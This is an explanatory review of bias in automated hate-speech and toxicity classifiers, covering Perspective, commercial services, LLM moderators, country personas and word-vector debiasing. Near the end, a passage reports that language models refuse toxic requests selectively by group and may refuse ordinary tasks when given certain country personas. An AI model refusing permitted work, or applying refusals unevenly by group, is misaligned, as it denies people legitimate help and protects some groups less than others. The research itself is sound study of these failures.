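In one example from the documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, "I am a lesbian" got a toxicity score of 0.51 and "I am a man" got 0.2. A website with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the first sentence.

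Gendered words can have the same effect. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, reported that a classifier trained on an existing dataset judged "You are a good woman" to be sexist. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) gives the same example and attributes the error to the word *woman*. It describes two datasets, one of about 18,000 tweets, 33% of them sexist, and one of about 60,000, 18.5% of them abusive.

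Park and colleagues tried three remedies that changed the word vectors or the training data. These could reduce the measured gender bias by 90% to 98%, which suggests that the vectors and the data caused most of it.

### Harmless posts that outrank hateful ones

A false positive rate applies to one threshold only, but websites choose different thresholds, and some use the scores just to sort posts for review. Borkan and colleagues therefore measured how well a classifier ranks posts. In this invented ranking, the group of interest is gay people:

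| Score | Post | Hateful | Names the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | A threat against gay people | Yes | Yes |
| 0.91 | An insult to gay people | Yes | Yes |
| 0.84 | "I am a gay man" | No | Yes |
| 0.80 | A threat against immigrants | Yes | No |
| 0.72 | "The gay choir sings on Friday" | No | Yes |
| 0.65 | An insult to women | Yes | No |
| 0.30 | "My bus was late again" | No | No |
| 0.10 | "Add the garlic last" | No | No |

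No threshold separates the hateful posts in this list from the harmless ones. At 0.6, the classifier flags both harmless posts about gay people. At 0.9, it flags neither, but it misses the threat against immigrants and the insult to women.

Borkan and colleagues used a standard measure called AUC (area under the curve), the share of pairs of one hateful and one harmless post in which the hateful post has the higher score. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. They calculated it for three kinds of pair:

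- Subgroup AUC uses only posts that name the group. In the list it is 1, because both attacks on gay people outrank both harmless posts about them.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless posts that name the group with hateful posts that don't. In the list, only one pair in four is in the right order, so it is 0.25. A low value leads to false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares hateful posts that name the group with harmless posts that don't. It is 1 in the list. A low value leads to missed hate.

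They applied these measures to the template phrases and two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier. Between the two versions, Jigsaw had added harmless training examples for some identity terms. These are some of the BPSN AUCs:

| Term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| *homosexual* | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| *gay* | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| *lesbian* | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| *transgender* | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| *straight* | 1.00 | 1.00 |

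In the first version, a harmless phrase containing *homosexual* scored higher than a toxic phrase about another group in 57% of pairs, which is worse than random ordering. Yet the subgroup AUC for the word was 0.98, meaning that when both phrases contained it, the classifier scored the toxic one higher in about 98% of pairs. The word raised the scores of both toxic and harmless phrases, much as a country name with a hostile vector does in a classifier that averages word vectors.

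Version 6 ranked far fewer harmless phrases above toxic ones, but the word *homosexual* still tended to raise a phrase's score. Borkan and colleagues compared harmless phrases with each other, and their figure implies that those with *homosexual* scored higher than those with other terms in about 95% of pairs. A website with a low threshold would therefore still be more likely to flag them than other harmless phrases.

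Tests on real comments revealed more bias than tests on templates. Borkan and colleagues had people label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and 450,000 of these for the identities they mention. The bias towards high scores was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people and weakest for comments about men, Christians and Asian people. For short comments about gay people, the scores that the classifier's first version gave to harmless and toxic comments overlapped almost completely.

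### Neutral statements, counter-speech and angry posts

In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a broader set of short test sentences with clear labels. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) reports that Röttger's team interviewed staff of non-governmental organisations and then wrote tests for 29 kinds of content. The sentences cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

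Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) reported in *Lost in Moderation* that academic models had trouble with counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and neutral statements that name a group. Perspective had fewer problems. It sometimes flagged sentences about particular groups too often, but the tests showed no systematic bias against any of them. This fits the improvement that Borkan and colleagues had measured between earlier versions of Perspective.

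Perspective still wrongly flagged most counter-speech, meaning sentences that denounce hate by quoting it or referring to it directly. It classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of them correctly, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. These sentences contain the same hostile words as the posts they object to.

Jin and colleagues used HateCheck to separate the effect of a group's name from the effect of the rest of the sentence. They selected 333 templates that exist for all seven groups, leaving out those with slurs for a particular group, and had several detectors score the resulting 2,331 sentences. They subtracted the median score for each template from the scores of its sentences, then averaged the differences for each group. If the seven versions of "I hate ___" have a median score of 0.80 and the version about Muslims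 scores 0.88, the name has raised the score by 0.08.

The tests covered Perspective, two academic models (HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta), and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built on its Llama language model. In all five, naming gay people, Black people or Muslims raised the score, and naming women or disabled people lowered it. The largest shift, 33.9 percentage points for Black people, was in ToxDect-roberta, a model trained specifically to reduce bias. The larger Llama Guard model was less biased than the smaller one.

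A shift in either direction causes errors. On a second set of test posts, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Perspective found 97% of the hateful posts about Black people but only 55% of those about disabled people. Its flags were correct for 84% of the posts it flagged about Black people and 98% of those about disabled people. The shift accounts for some of these errors, but removing it introduces others. When Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift from the scores, Perspective found 75% of the hateful posts about disabled people, and the share of correct flags for posts about Black people rose to 89%, but it found only 84% of the hateful posts about Black people.

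Emotion was a source of error too. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 identify the emotions in each post, and then checked how often the detectors recognised harmless posts as harmless:

| Emotion in the harmless post | HateBERT | ToxDect-roberta | Perspective | Llama Guard 3, small | Llama Guard 3, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 91% | 85% | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Negative | 32% | 48% | 83% | 85% | 94% |

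HateBERT flagged about two thirds of harmless posts that expressed disapproval, sadness or another negative emotion. An angry post about an attack on a mosque is therefore more likely to be flagged, because both the word *Muslims* and the anger raise its score. The newest and largest of the five detectors made far fewer such mistakes. However, the test posts were machine-written, which probably made them easier to classify than real ones, and GPT-4 made some errors in labelling their emotions.

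### African American English

The errors described so far depend on whom a post is about, but a post's dialect can also affect how it is classified. Many African Americans use African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, pronunciation and spellings. A 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues found that surface features of this dialect were more strongly correlated with hate speech labels than features of what they called White-aligned English.

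Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran these on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black Americans and 14.5 million by people who mostly used language associated with white Americans. These are the shares of tweets that four of the classifiers assigned to each label:

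| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Tweets with words from a hate-speech lexicon | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Tweets from ten harassment-related searches | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Random tweets with some likely abuse added | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% |
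| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Nobody had labelled the tweets as abusive or harmless, so these are not false positive rates. Some of the gap may come from words that the two groups use at different rates. One spelling of the n-word, which African Americans typically use innocuously, was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets.

Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tweets that all contained that word. The gaps mostly shrank, and some reversed. The classifier trained on tweets from the lexicon labelled 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hateful, but it labelled more of the Black-aligned tweets as offensive. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained mainly on random tweets labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hateful. Vocabulary explains much of the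 difference, but probably not all of it.

The classifiers used weighted word counts and no pre-trained vectors, so their reaction to the dialect must have come from the labelled tweets, as did the reaction to *football* in Waseem and Hovy's data. But a neutral word's association affects anyone who mentions the group, including outsiders and journalists, whereas a dialect's association affects its speakers whatever they write about. The dialect's association is also spread over many spellings and phrases, so changing one word in a template can't test for it.

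Annotators also need different information for the two problems. They can judge "I am a gay man" from the sentence alone, but to judge a casual use of the n-word, they may need to know who is speaking and to whom. Fortune (2019) mentions giving annotators more context about writers' race as one possible remedy, and quotes Jigsaw's reply that "context really matters".

### Error rates of commercial services

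Hartmann and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison of moderation services that companies can buy or use free of charge. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to five services and measured their errors on four labelled datasets. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed:

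| Service | Civil Comments (long comments) | HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | SBIC (posts with implied stereotypes) | ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
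| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. The published accuracy is 70.3% and half the texts were hateful, so the miss rate should be about 54%. Perspective's low false positive rate on Civil Comments may make it look better than it is, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published that dataset.

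Error rates differ as much between datasets as between services, so no single rate describes a service. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people as hateful, although only 200 were. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

Hartmann and colleagues also replaced names of marginalised groups with names of dominant ones in otherwise identical sentences. On average, *gay* raised the score by 0.24, while the broader term *LGBTQ+* raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than the matching terms for white people. Scores from OpenAI's service changed least when the names were swapped.

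Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives to find out why the sentences had been flagged. Neutral statements about a group and descriptive statements together accounted for 53% of the reasons they recorded for Google, 36% for Amazon and Microsoft, 27% for OpenAI and 22% for Perspective. They thought that 10% of the sampled false positives for OpenAI and 13% of those for Perspective were hateful after all, so some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels.

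The rarity of hate increases the share of flags that are wrong, as it did for code words such as *Skype*. Suppose Perspective had its Civil Comments error rates on a website where one comment in 100 is hateful. Out of 10,000 comments, it would flag 79 of the 100 hateful ones and about 327 harmless ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. If harmless comments about one group are wrongly flagged more often than other harmless comments, they make up a disproportionate share of those 327.

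The rates are already more than two years old, and companies change their models without notice. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to check its old scores.

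### Reclaimed slurs and language-model moderators

Platforms are replacing services like Perspective with language models that apply a written policy. Reclaimed slurs are a hard test for these models because the word is a slur and only the context makes the post harmless. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems and Perspective on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

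The systems' agreement with the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for a sexist insult and lowest for the n-word, for which nearly every system did worse than chance. A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

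WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The test is somewhat unfair, since its makers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Google's ShieldGemma, another moderation model, improved when Chance and Chang added a line to its policy allowing reclaimed language. The line lowered its scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more lenient without getting much better at telling the two apart.

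The general-purpose models in this test, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, are well behind the newest ones, which may do better. Still, the results show that a model that processes the whole sentence and applies a written policy can classify a post largely by one word.

### Hate without slurs, and who bears the errors

A classifier that relies on certain words also misses hateful text that doesn't contain those words. In the 2024 tests, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. One of the hateful texts claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a group.

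Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.829, so it usually ranked hateful texts above harmless ones. Many of its misses therefore came from a threshold too high for such subtle texts. With a lower threshold, it would catch more hateful texts but also flag more harmless ones.

Pleasant words can cause a classifier to miss hate, whereas *gay* or *Muslim* can cause false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the services' mistakes and found that *lucky*, *health* and *brave* were among the words that made hateful texts look harmless. New or indirect names for a group also caused misses, accounting for 8% to 15% of the reasons the researchers recorded for missed hate, depending on the service.

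The same people can suffer from both false flags and missed insults. Gay people are more likely than others to write "I am gay", and they are also the targets of the veiled insults that classifiers miss. Speakers of African American English risk false flags even when they don't mention a group. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* reports that engineers at Meta found in 2019 that a moderation algorithm on Instagram was 50% more likely to ban Black users than white users. This difference doesn't by itself show how many of the bans were mistaken.

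The harm from a false positive depends on what the website does with flagged posts. If it deletes every post above a threshold, people can no longer discuss being gay there. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with *gay* may appear sooner than others. Human reviewers can also correct for a known bias. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that the *New York Times* tested Perspective for such errors and told its moderators about the results.

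False alarms can also affect people who never see a flag, because developers have used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data. Perspective flags reclaimed slurs, African American English and posts about LGBTQ people too often, so this filtering removes a disproportionate amount of such text. Hartmann and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that the resulting models understand these communities less well. This could be one reason newer moderators do so badly on the n-word, but Chance and Chang could not determine the cause from their results.

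## Country names and nationality in classifiers and LLM moderators

In August 2017, a month after publishing the tutorial on racist sentiment classifiers, Robyn Speer typed some of its sentences into Google's Perspective service. The scores are meant to show how likely readers are to find a text toxic. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* lists these:

| Sentence | Score |
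|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 9% |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 29% |
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% |
| Hello, my name is Shaniqua | 21% |
| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% |
| Islam is a major world religion | 66% |

A website using a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged only the sentence about Islam. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would also have flagged the sentence about the Mexican meal, but not the one about the Italian meal.

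According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's documentation describes scores normalised on a set of texts of which half were toxic. A score of 29% therefore does not mean that 29 in 100 such sentences are toxic. If the scores were accurate probabilities for that set, then on a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, 29% would correspond to about 4%, and 9% to about 1%. The absolute risk is much smaller than the scores suggest, but it is still about four times as high for the Mexican meal as for the Italian one.

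Speer's explanation was that Perspective worked like the tutorial's classifier and treated words as toxic if word2vec placed them among negative words. The two systems did rank the food sentences and the names in the same order. But labelled comments can produce the same ranking without pre-trained vectors, as they did for *football*, and we can't tell from six sentences whether the vectors or the comments were responsible.

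### Nationality words in later versions of Perspective

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues did a larger test in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021). They ran Perspective on 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and looked for words unusually common in the tweets it rated toxic in one particular country. They found between 260 and 666 such words per country. Some were insults, and others were words that people often use in angry tweets.

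To separate the two, the researchers wrote 33 sentences about a "person", ranging from friendly to hostile, and replaced *person* with each word in turn. They grouped the words by how they changed the scores. Strong insults pushed every sentence close to the maximum score. Another group raised the scores mostly for sentences in the middle of the range, and for India it included *indian*, *pakistani*, *arabs*, *muslim* and *hindu*, but also *italian* and *australian*. So Perspective gave higher scores to sentences with nationality words more generally, even for nationalities that English speakers rarely insult.

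Part of that reaction may be correct. "I really dislike" followed by a nationality is more hostile than "I really dislike" followed by *person*, because it now expresses dislike of someone as a member of a group. That excuse doesn't cover "You are a Tamilian!", which scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. (Tamilians are people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu.)

Ghosh and colleagues also asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. In India, raters found the words in the nationality group no more offensive than words that hardly changed the scores, which supports the view that Perspective was wrong about them. Raters in Nigeria found the corresponding group more offensive, but that group also contained words such as *maggot*.

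Perspective also scored local abuse too low. It gave a sentence containing a common Hindi swear word 0.10, but gave the same sentence 0.97 with the English equivalent. An Indian user could therefore get a much higher score for naming an ethnic group than for swearing at someone in Hindi.

A toxicity score can depend on the language of a text as well as its subject. Nogara, Pierri and Cresci (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German texts markedly higher toxicity scores than texts in other languages, and that the difference held across translations, topics and sources. This bias affects people who write in German, whether or not they mention Germany.

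Results from the 2024 tests of commercial services were more mixed, with terms for Latino people often scoring lower than terms for white people. But when Hartmann and colleagues estimated which words contributed most to false alarms, *chinese* was near the top for OpenAI's service on one dataset, and *israeli* also appeared in the results. In Microsoft's service and Perspective, *asian* and *latin* sometimes made hateful posts look harmless. The 34 pairs of terms that the researchers swapped included no country names, so the tests can't show whether *Mexican* still raised a score.

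Speer's figures don't apply to the current service either, because Jigsaw has retrained the model since 2017, and little time remains to test it again before the service closes. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February. It gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure and offers no help with moving to another service.

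Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to look for nationality bias in those scores, but they won't be able to change a word in a sentence and score it again. OpenAI's free moderation service, one of the likely replacements, carries a similar risk because the company can change the model without changing its name.

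### Swapping personal names in real tweets

Templates such as "You are a ___" are much simpler than what people post. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, therefore started from 8,891 randomly chosen English tweets. Software replaced each personal name in them with a common name of the same gender from a particular country. It made 50 versions of each tweet per country, drawing on lists of more than 44,000 first and last names.

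The experiment replaced personal names in tweets, for example changing *Alexander* to a typical Moroccan name. It never inserted *Morocco* or *Moroccan*, although the paper sometimes refers to the effect of "country names". In a check of 100 cases, 88% of the words that the software had identified as personal names were names, so some of the replacements produced nonsense.

The researchers ran the tweets through four widely used classifiers for Twitter, all based on RoBERTa or its multilingual relative. The sentiment classifier alone had more than four million downloads a month. The table gives the change in the number of tweets with each label, compared with the original tweets:

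| Names typical of | Negative sentiment | Anger | Offensive | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | +2.7% | +4.8% | +23.5% |
| United States | +5.0% | +4.0% | +6.1% | +22.0% |
| Germany | +6.4% | −0.2% | +3.3% | +19.0% |
| France | +7.7% | −2.5% | +0.1% | +10.5% |
| India | +7.9% | +8.7% | −1.6% | +10.0% |
| Poland | +3.4% | −2.4% | −1.3% | +9.5% |
| Turkey | +6.8% | +4.8% | −0.3% | +7.5% |
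| Morocco | +4.2% | +60.3% | −4.9% | +2.0% |

British names raised the number of hate labels most and Moroccan names least (last column), the reverse of what one would expect if disfavoured nationalities attracted hate flags. Yet Moroccan names raised the number of anger labels by 60.3%, far more than any other country's names.

Swapping in names from every country tested raised the number of negative and hateful labels. Barriere and Cifuentes think the swaps make tweets slightly unnatural, which would push all the results in the same direction. Comparing countries with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the original tweets. Tweets with British names got about 21% more hate labels than the same tweets with Moroccan names.

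### Why British names raised the hate count

The hate percentages probably come from very few tweets. All the percentages, including those for seven countries not shown in the table, are multiples of 0.5%. This would happen if the starting total was 200 flagged versions, since each additional version would add 0.5%. At 50 versions per tweet, that is four tweets. British names would then have added 47 flagged versions and Moroccan names four. A single borderline tweet that the classifier flagged with 47 of its 50 British names could account for the whole British increase.

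The number of non-hateful labels changed only slightly, which fits this reading and implies that the software found names in only about 500 of the 8,891 tweets.

The other classifiers' labels were more common. Similar arithmetic suggests that nearly 40 of the original tweets had the "offensive" label and about 90 had the "anger" label. The 60.3% rise for Moroccan names would therefore bring the share of angry tweets from about 18% to 28%, too large a change for one unusual tweet to cause. The offensive labels also support the direction of the hate result, because American and British names increased them and Moroccan names reduced them.

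Barriere and Cifuentes tested whether the familiarity of a name explains such differences. They measured how unpredictable each version of a tweet was for the underlying language model by hiding its words one at a time, much as in the test for offensive stereotyping in BERT. Among versions of the same tweet, more unpredictable ones tended to get a lower probability of positive sentiment, with a correlation of −0.14. For hate, the correlation was only 0.02. Familiarity therefore explains about 2% of the variation in sentiment and almost none of the variation in hate.

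Another experiment makes familiarity an even less likely explanation for the hate result. When the researchers translated the tweets into Basque and Maori, which the English hate classifier had not learned, the more surprising translations tended to get higher hate scores, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.22. If unfamiliar names had the same effect, Moroccan names should have produced more hate labels than British ones.

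The classifier may associate hate with certain phrasings. If its training examples contained many insults aimed at people with English names, a tweet that insults "Jack" would resemble them more than one that insults "Youssef". A Moroccan name could then make the tweet look less like typical hate speech even while making it look angrier. Nobody has tested this explanation for these classifiers, but it also fits the offensive labels.

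The anger result is harder to interpret because the emotion classifier must choose between joy, optimism, anger and sadness, with no neutral label. With Moroccan names, optimism fell by 33.2%, sadness by 17.4% and joy by 9.0%. Some of the tweets that changed label may have expressed little emotion, so a small shift in their scores could have been enough to move them to "anger".

The experiment shows that a disfavoured nationality does not always lead to hate flags. A name's associations can affect one label and leave another almost unchanged, or even make it less likely. If the pattern for hate is real, a platform using this classifier would be more likely to miss abuse of someone with a Moroccan name than the same abuse of someone with a British one.

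But a personal name is a poor substitute for a country's name. *Youssef* and *Morocco* appear in different contexts in training data, and an insult to one man isn't an attack on a nationality. The results for names therefore don't contradict the evidence that *china* moved towards slurs on /pol/ during COVID-19, and they don't show how a classifier would react to *china*.

### Names in other languages

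In an earlier experiment, reported in *Are Text Classifiers Xenophobic?*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) varied the language of the text as well as the name. They tested the multilingual sentiment classifier on tweets in European languages, Arabic and Turkish. The classifier generally rated tweets most positively when the name came from a country where people speak the language of the tweet. French names did best in French tweets, for instance, and Hungarian names in Hungarian ones.

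There were exceptions. Italian names did well in Spanish tweets, but Spanish names did not. Polish names did surprisingly well in Portuguese tweets. Moroccan names got the best results in Arabic tweets, even though the researchers had inserted them in the Latin alphabet.

They called this pattern "AI model xenophobia", but it differs from a fixed bias against certain nationalities. If a Moroccan name simply had a vector with hostile associations, it should lower the sentiment score in Arabic as well as in English. A classifier that gives more positive scores to names common in the text's language would produce these results without having learned any hostile associations with Morocco.

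Barriere and Cifuentes also tested a model that classifies whether a comment is for or against a proposal, using English comments from the Conference on the Future of Europe, an online consultation that ran from 2021 to 2022. The number of comments labelled "in favour" fell by 3% with British men's names and by 12% with Turkish men's names. However, the number labelled "against" rose more with British names (13%) than with Turkish ones (5%).

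That resembles the hate result. The classifier may be more likely to assign a strong label of either kind when names are familiar, while foreign names move some comments towards the middle category. The percentages don't show how many comments changed, so the same caution about small numbers applies.

### Country personas for language models

A language model can judge a post from written instructions, which may name a country even if the post doesn't. For example, chatbots with a memory feature can add a user's country to the text the model processes. *Personalisation or Prejudice?* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2026) tested how this might affect judgements of hate speech.

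The researchers used 24,132 labelled English posts by people whose countries were known, and kept 4,826 of them for testing. The prompt told a model to take on the identity of someone from a given country, answer strictly as that person, and reply "True" for hate speech or "False" for anything else. In the paper's opening example, Llama 3.1 labelled a post about hating songs sung by girls as hate speech for a user from the United States but not for one from Saudi Arabia.

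Five open models took part. The table compares the share of hateful posts that they missed with and without a country in the prompt. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, so it also falls if a model flags too many harmless ones:

| Model | Missed hate, no country | Missed hate, with country | Macro F1, no country | Macro F1, with country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.4% | 71.4% | 74.3 | 62.7 |
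| Mistral Nemo | 17.0% | 30.7% | 80.6 | 75.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 54.1% | 75.1% | 60.8 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 42.4% | 31.8% | 74.1 | 55.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.7% | 6.1% | 66.4 | 59.6 |

Every model became less accurate. Llama, Nemo and Gemma missed more hate. DeepSeek and Phi missed slightly less, but their lower F1 scores mean they flagged more harmless posts.

Translating the posts into the country's language without naming the country had little effect on how much hate the models missed. Llama missed 32.2% of hateful posts and Nemo missed 17.5%. With both the country persona and the translation, those rates rose to 71.2% and 26.6%, so most of the change came from the persona.

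Llama's miss rate also varied with the persona's country. It missed 62% of the hateful posts when answering as someone from Nigeria or Uganda, 64% as someone from China, about 79% as someone from Russia or Brunei, and 92% as someone from North Korea. The rates for British and American personas were lower, at 54% and 60%, but they aren't directly comparable because those personas judged only posts by British and American authors. The British persona judged about 50 hateful posts, compared with more than 1,300 in the full test.

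Piot and colleagues chose their twelve additional countries from the lower end of rankings for human rights, women's rights or LGBTQ rights. The models may have relied on a stereotype that people there tolerate hate, and the prompt encouraged this because it required strict adherence to the identity. A chatbot that only stores that its user lives in Qatar would probably be affected less. But even a British persona produced a higher miss rate than the prompt without a country, so role-play itself may account for some of the increase.

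Mistral Nemo showed a different pattern. Its rates were similar for most countries, but it missed 46.7% of the hateful posts as an Australian. The researchers suggest that the model had learned about prejudice against refugees in Australia. But there were only about 112 hateful posts by Australian authors, so the result could also reflect what those authors wrote about.

Many of the labels are also doubtful. Piot and colleagues examined 100 hateful-labelled posts missed by versions of Llama and Nemo that they had trained further to reduce the bias. They questioned the label on 74% of them, including a post whose author said they hated racist people. The true miss rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones. But wrong labels can't easily explain why the same model judged the same posts differently for Nigeria and Russia.

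A nationality in the instructions changes the standard the model applies, whereas in Speer's food sentences the nationality was in the text and affected its score. Naming a country with a bad reputation in the instructions can lead to fewer flags. A platform can avoid this by leaving the user's country out of the prompt, but moderators sometimes need to know where a post comes from to recognise local insults.

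### Swapped nationalities and refusals

Researchers now use language models to write test sentences. *BTC-SAM* (2025) generates sentence pairs for testing sentiment classifiers. One pair describes a craft market full of *Palestinian* or *Russian* shoppers trying on fur hats. These sentences are more varied than "Let's go get ___ food", but the added detail can spoil the comparison. Fur hats fit a stereotype of Russians, so a classifier might score the two versions differently because one is less expected. Another pair swaps *Israeli* and *American* in a sentence about critics of a government, which also changes who the critics are.

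*Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaces nationality labels with typical personal names in tests of language models, using lists of names for nationalities from Afghan to Italian. Asking a model the same questions with labels and then with names directly tests whether labels and names have the same effect, a question the experiments on tweets did not settle.

A moderator can also fail by refusing to answer. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models toxic requests about people of different nationalities, religions, genders and sexual orientations, and recorded whether the models complied, partly refused or fully refused. Across various models, refusals depended on the group in the request. A model might therefore refuse to insult one nationality but insult another, which protects some people better than others.

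Since all those requests were toxic, the results don't show whether models refuse harmless questions about certain nationalities. To test this, one could ask models what people in each country eat for breakfast and count the refusals.

The persona experiment provides weak evidence that a country's name can stop a model from doing an ordinary task. Piot and colleagues removed replies that were neither "True" nor "False", such as those saying the model could not perform the action. Their published counts imply that Llama gave usable answers for all of the roughly 1,316 hateful posts with a Nigerian persona, about 1,090 with a Saudi persona and about 564 with a North Korean persona. Some of the missing replies may have been in the wrong format, but the posts and the question were the same for every persona.

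## Ways to correct the vectors, the data and the training

Developers can try to stop a classifier from reacting to a country's name by changing the word vectors, the labelled examples, the training procedure or the finished scores. Any of these changes can also make the classifier miss hateful posts, because the name often identifies the target.

### Two sentences about Pakistan

Suppose a classifier adds up points for the words in a sentence and flags any total above 1.5. The three invented versions below all give 1 point to "should be thrown out", but they treat *Pakistan* differently. A rude remark about some colleagues is included for comparison.

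| Sentence | Leans on the name | Blind to the name | Uses the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone from Pakistan is welcome here | 2, flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone from Pakistan should be thrown out | 3, flagged | 1 | 2, flagged |
| Everyone from the night shift should be thrown out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The version that relies on the name gives *Pakistan* 2 points in every sentence where it appears, so it flags the welcome as well as the hateful sentence. The blind version gives the name no points, so it scores Pakistanis and the night shift alike and misses the hateful sentence. A threshold of 0.5 would catch that sentence but would also flag the remark about the night shift.

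The version that uses the combination gives the name a point only when it appears beside a hostile phrase, and it classifies all three sentences correctly. This requires a model in which words affect one another, such as BERT. A classifier that only adds up words could also classify these three sentences correctly by giving 1 point for the name and 1 for the phrase. But the welcoming sentence would then score two thirds of the threshold, and a harmless sentence about a bombing in Pakistan could easily cross it.

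### Subtracting a direction from the vectors

The best-known repair for static embeddings comes from a 2016 paper on gender by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. They estimated a "gender direction" from ten pairs of words such as *man* and *woman*, and removed it from the vectors of words that should be neutral. If $b$ is a vector of length 1 in the unwanted direction, the corrected vector for a word $w$ is

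$$w_d=w-(w\cdot b)\,b$$

For a country name, $b$ might point from pleasant words toward hostile ones. If the name's vector is (2, 1) and $b$ is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2, and the corrected vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with $b$ is 0, so the name's vector no longer points toward either group of words.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this subtraction has the same effect as training on text without the association. They call a word unbiased with respect to a pair of words, say *filthy* and *clean*, if it has the same entry for both in the table that the embedding method factorises. If the fit is perfect, the entry for word $w$ and neighbour $x$ is the dot product of $w$ with the context vector $x_c$. The entries for $x$ and $y$ are therefore equal when

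$$w\cdot(x_c-y_c)=0$$

In the ideal case, each context vector is the same multiple $\lambda$ of the word's own vector, so $x_c-y_c=\lambda(x-y)$. The correction makes $w_d$ perpendicular to $x-y$, so the two entries become equal.

Real embeddings meet these conditions only in part, because the fit is never perfect. The guarantee also fails if developers first rescale the vectors to length 1, as the 2016 paper suggested, because the lengths contain information. With several word pairs, they have to remove every direction that the pairs' differences span, not just the main one. The guarantee covers only the listed pairs, so a vector corrected for *man* and *woman* may still be more strongly associated with *policeman* than with *policewoman*.

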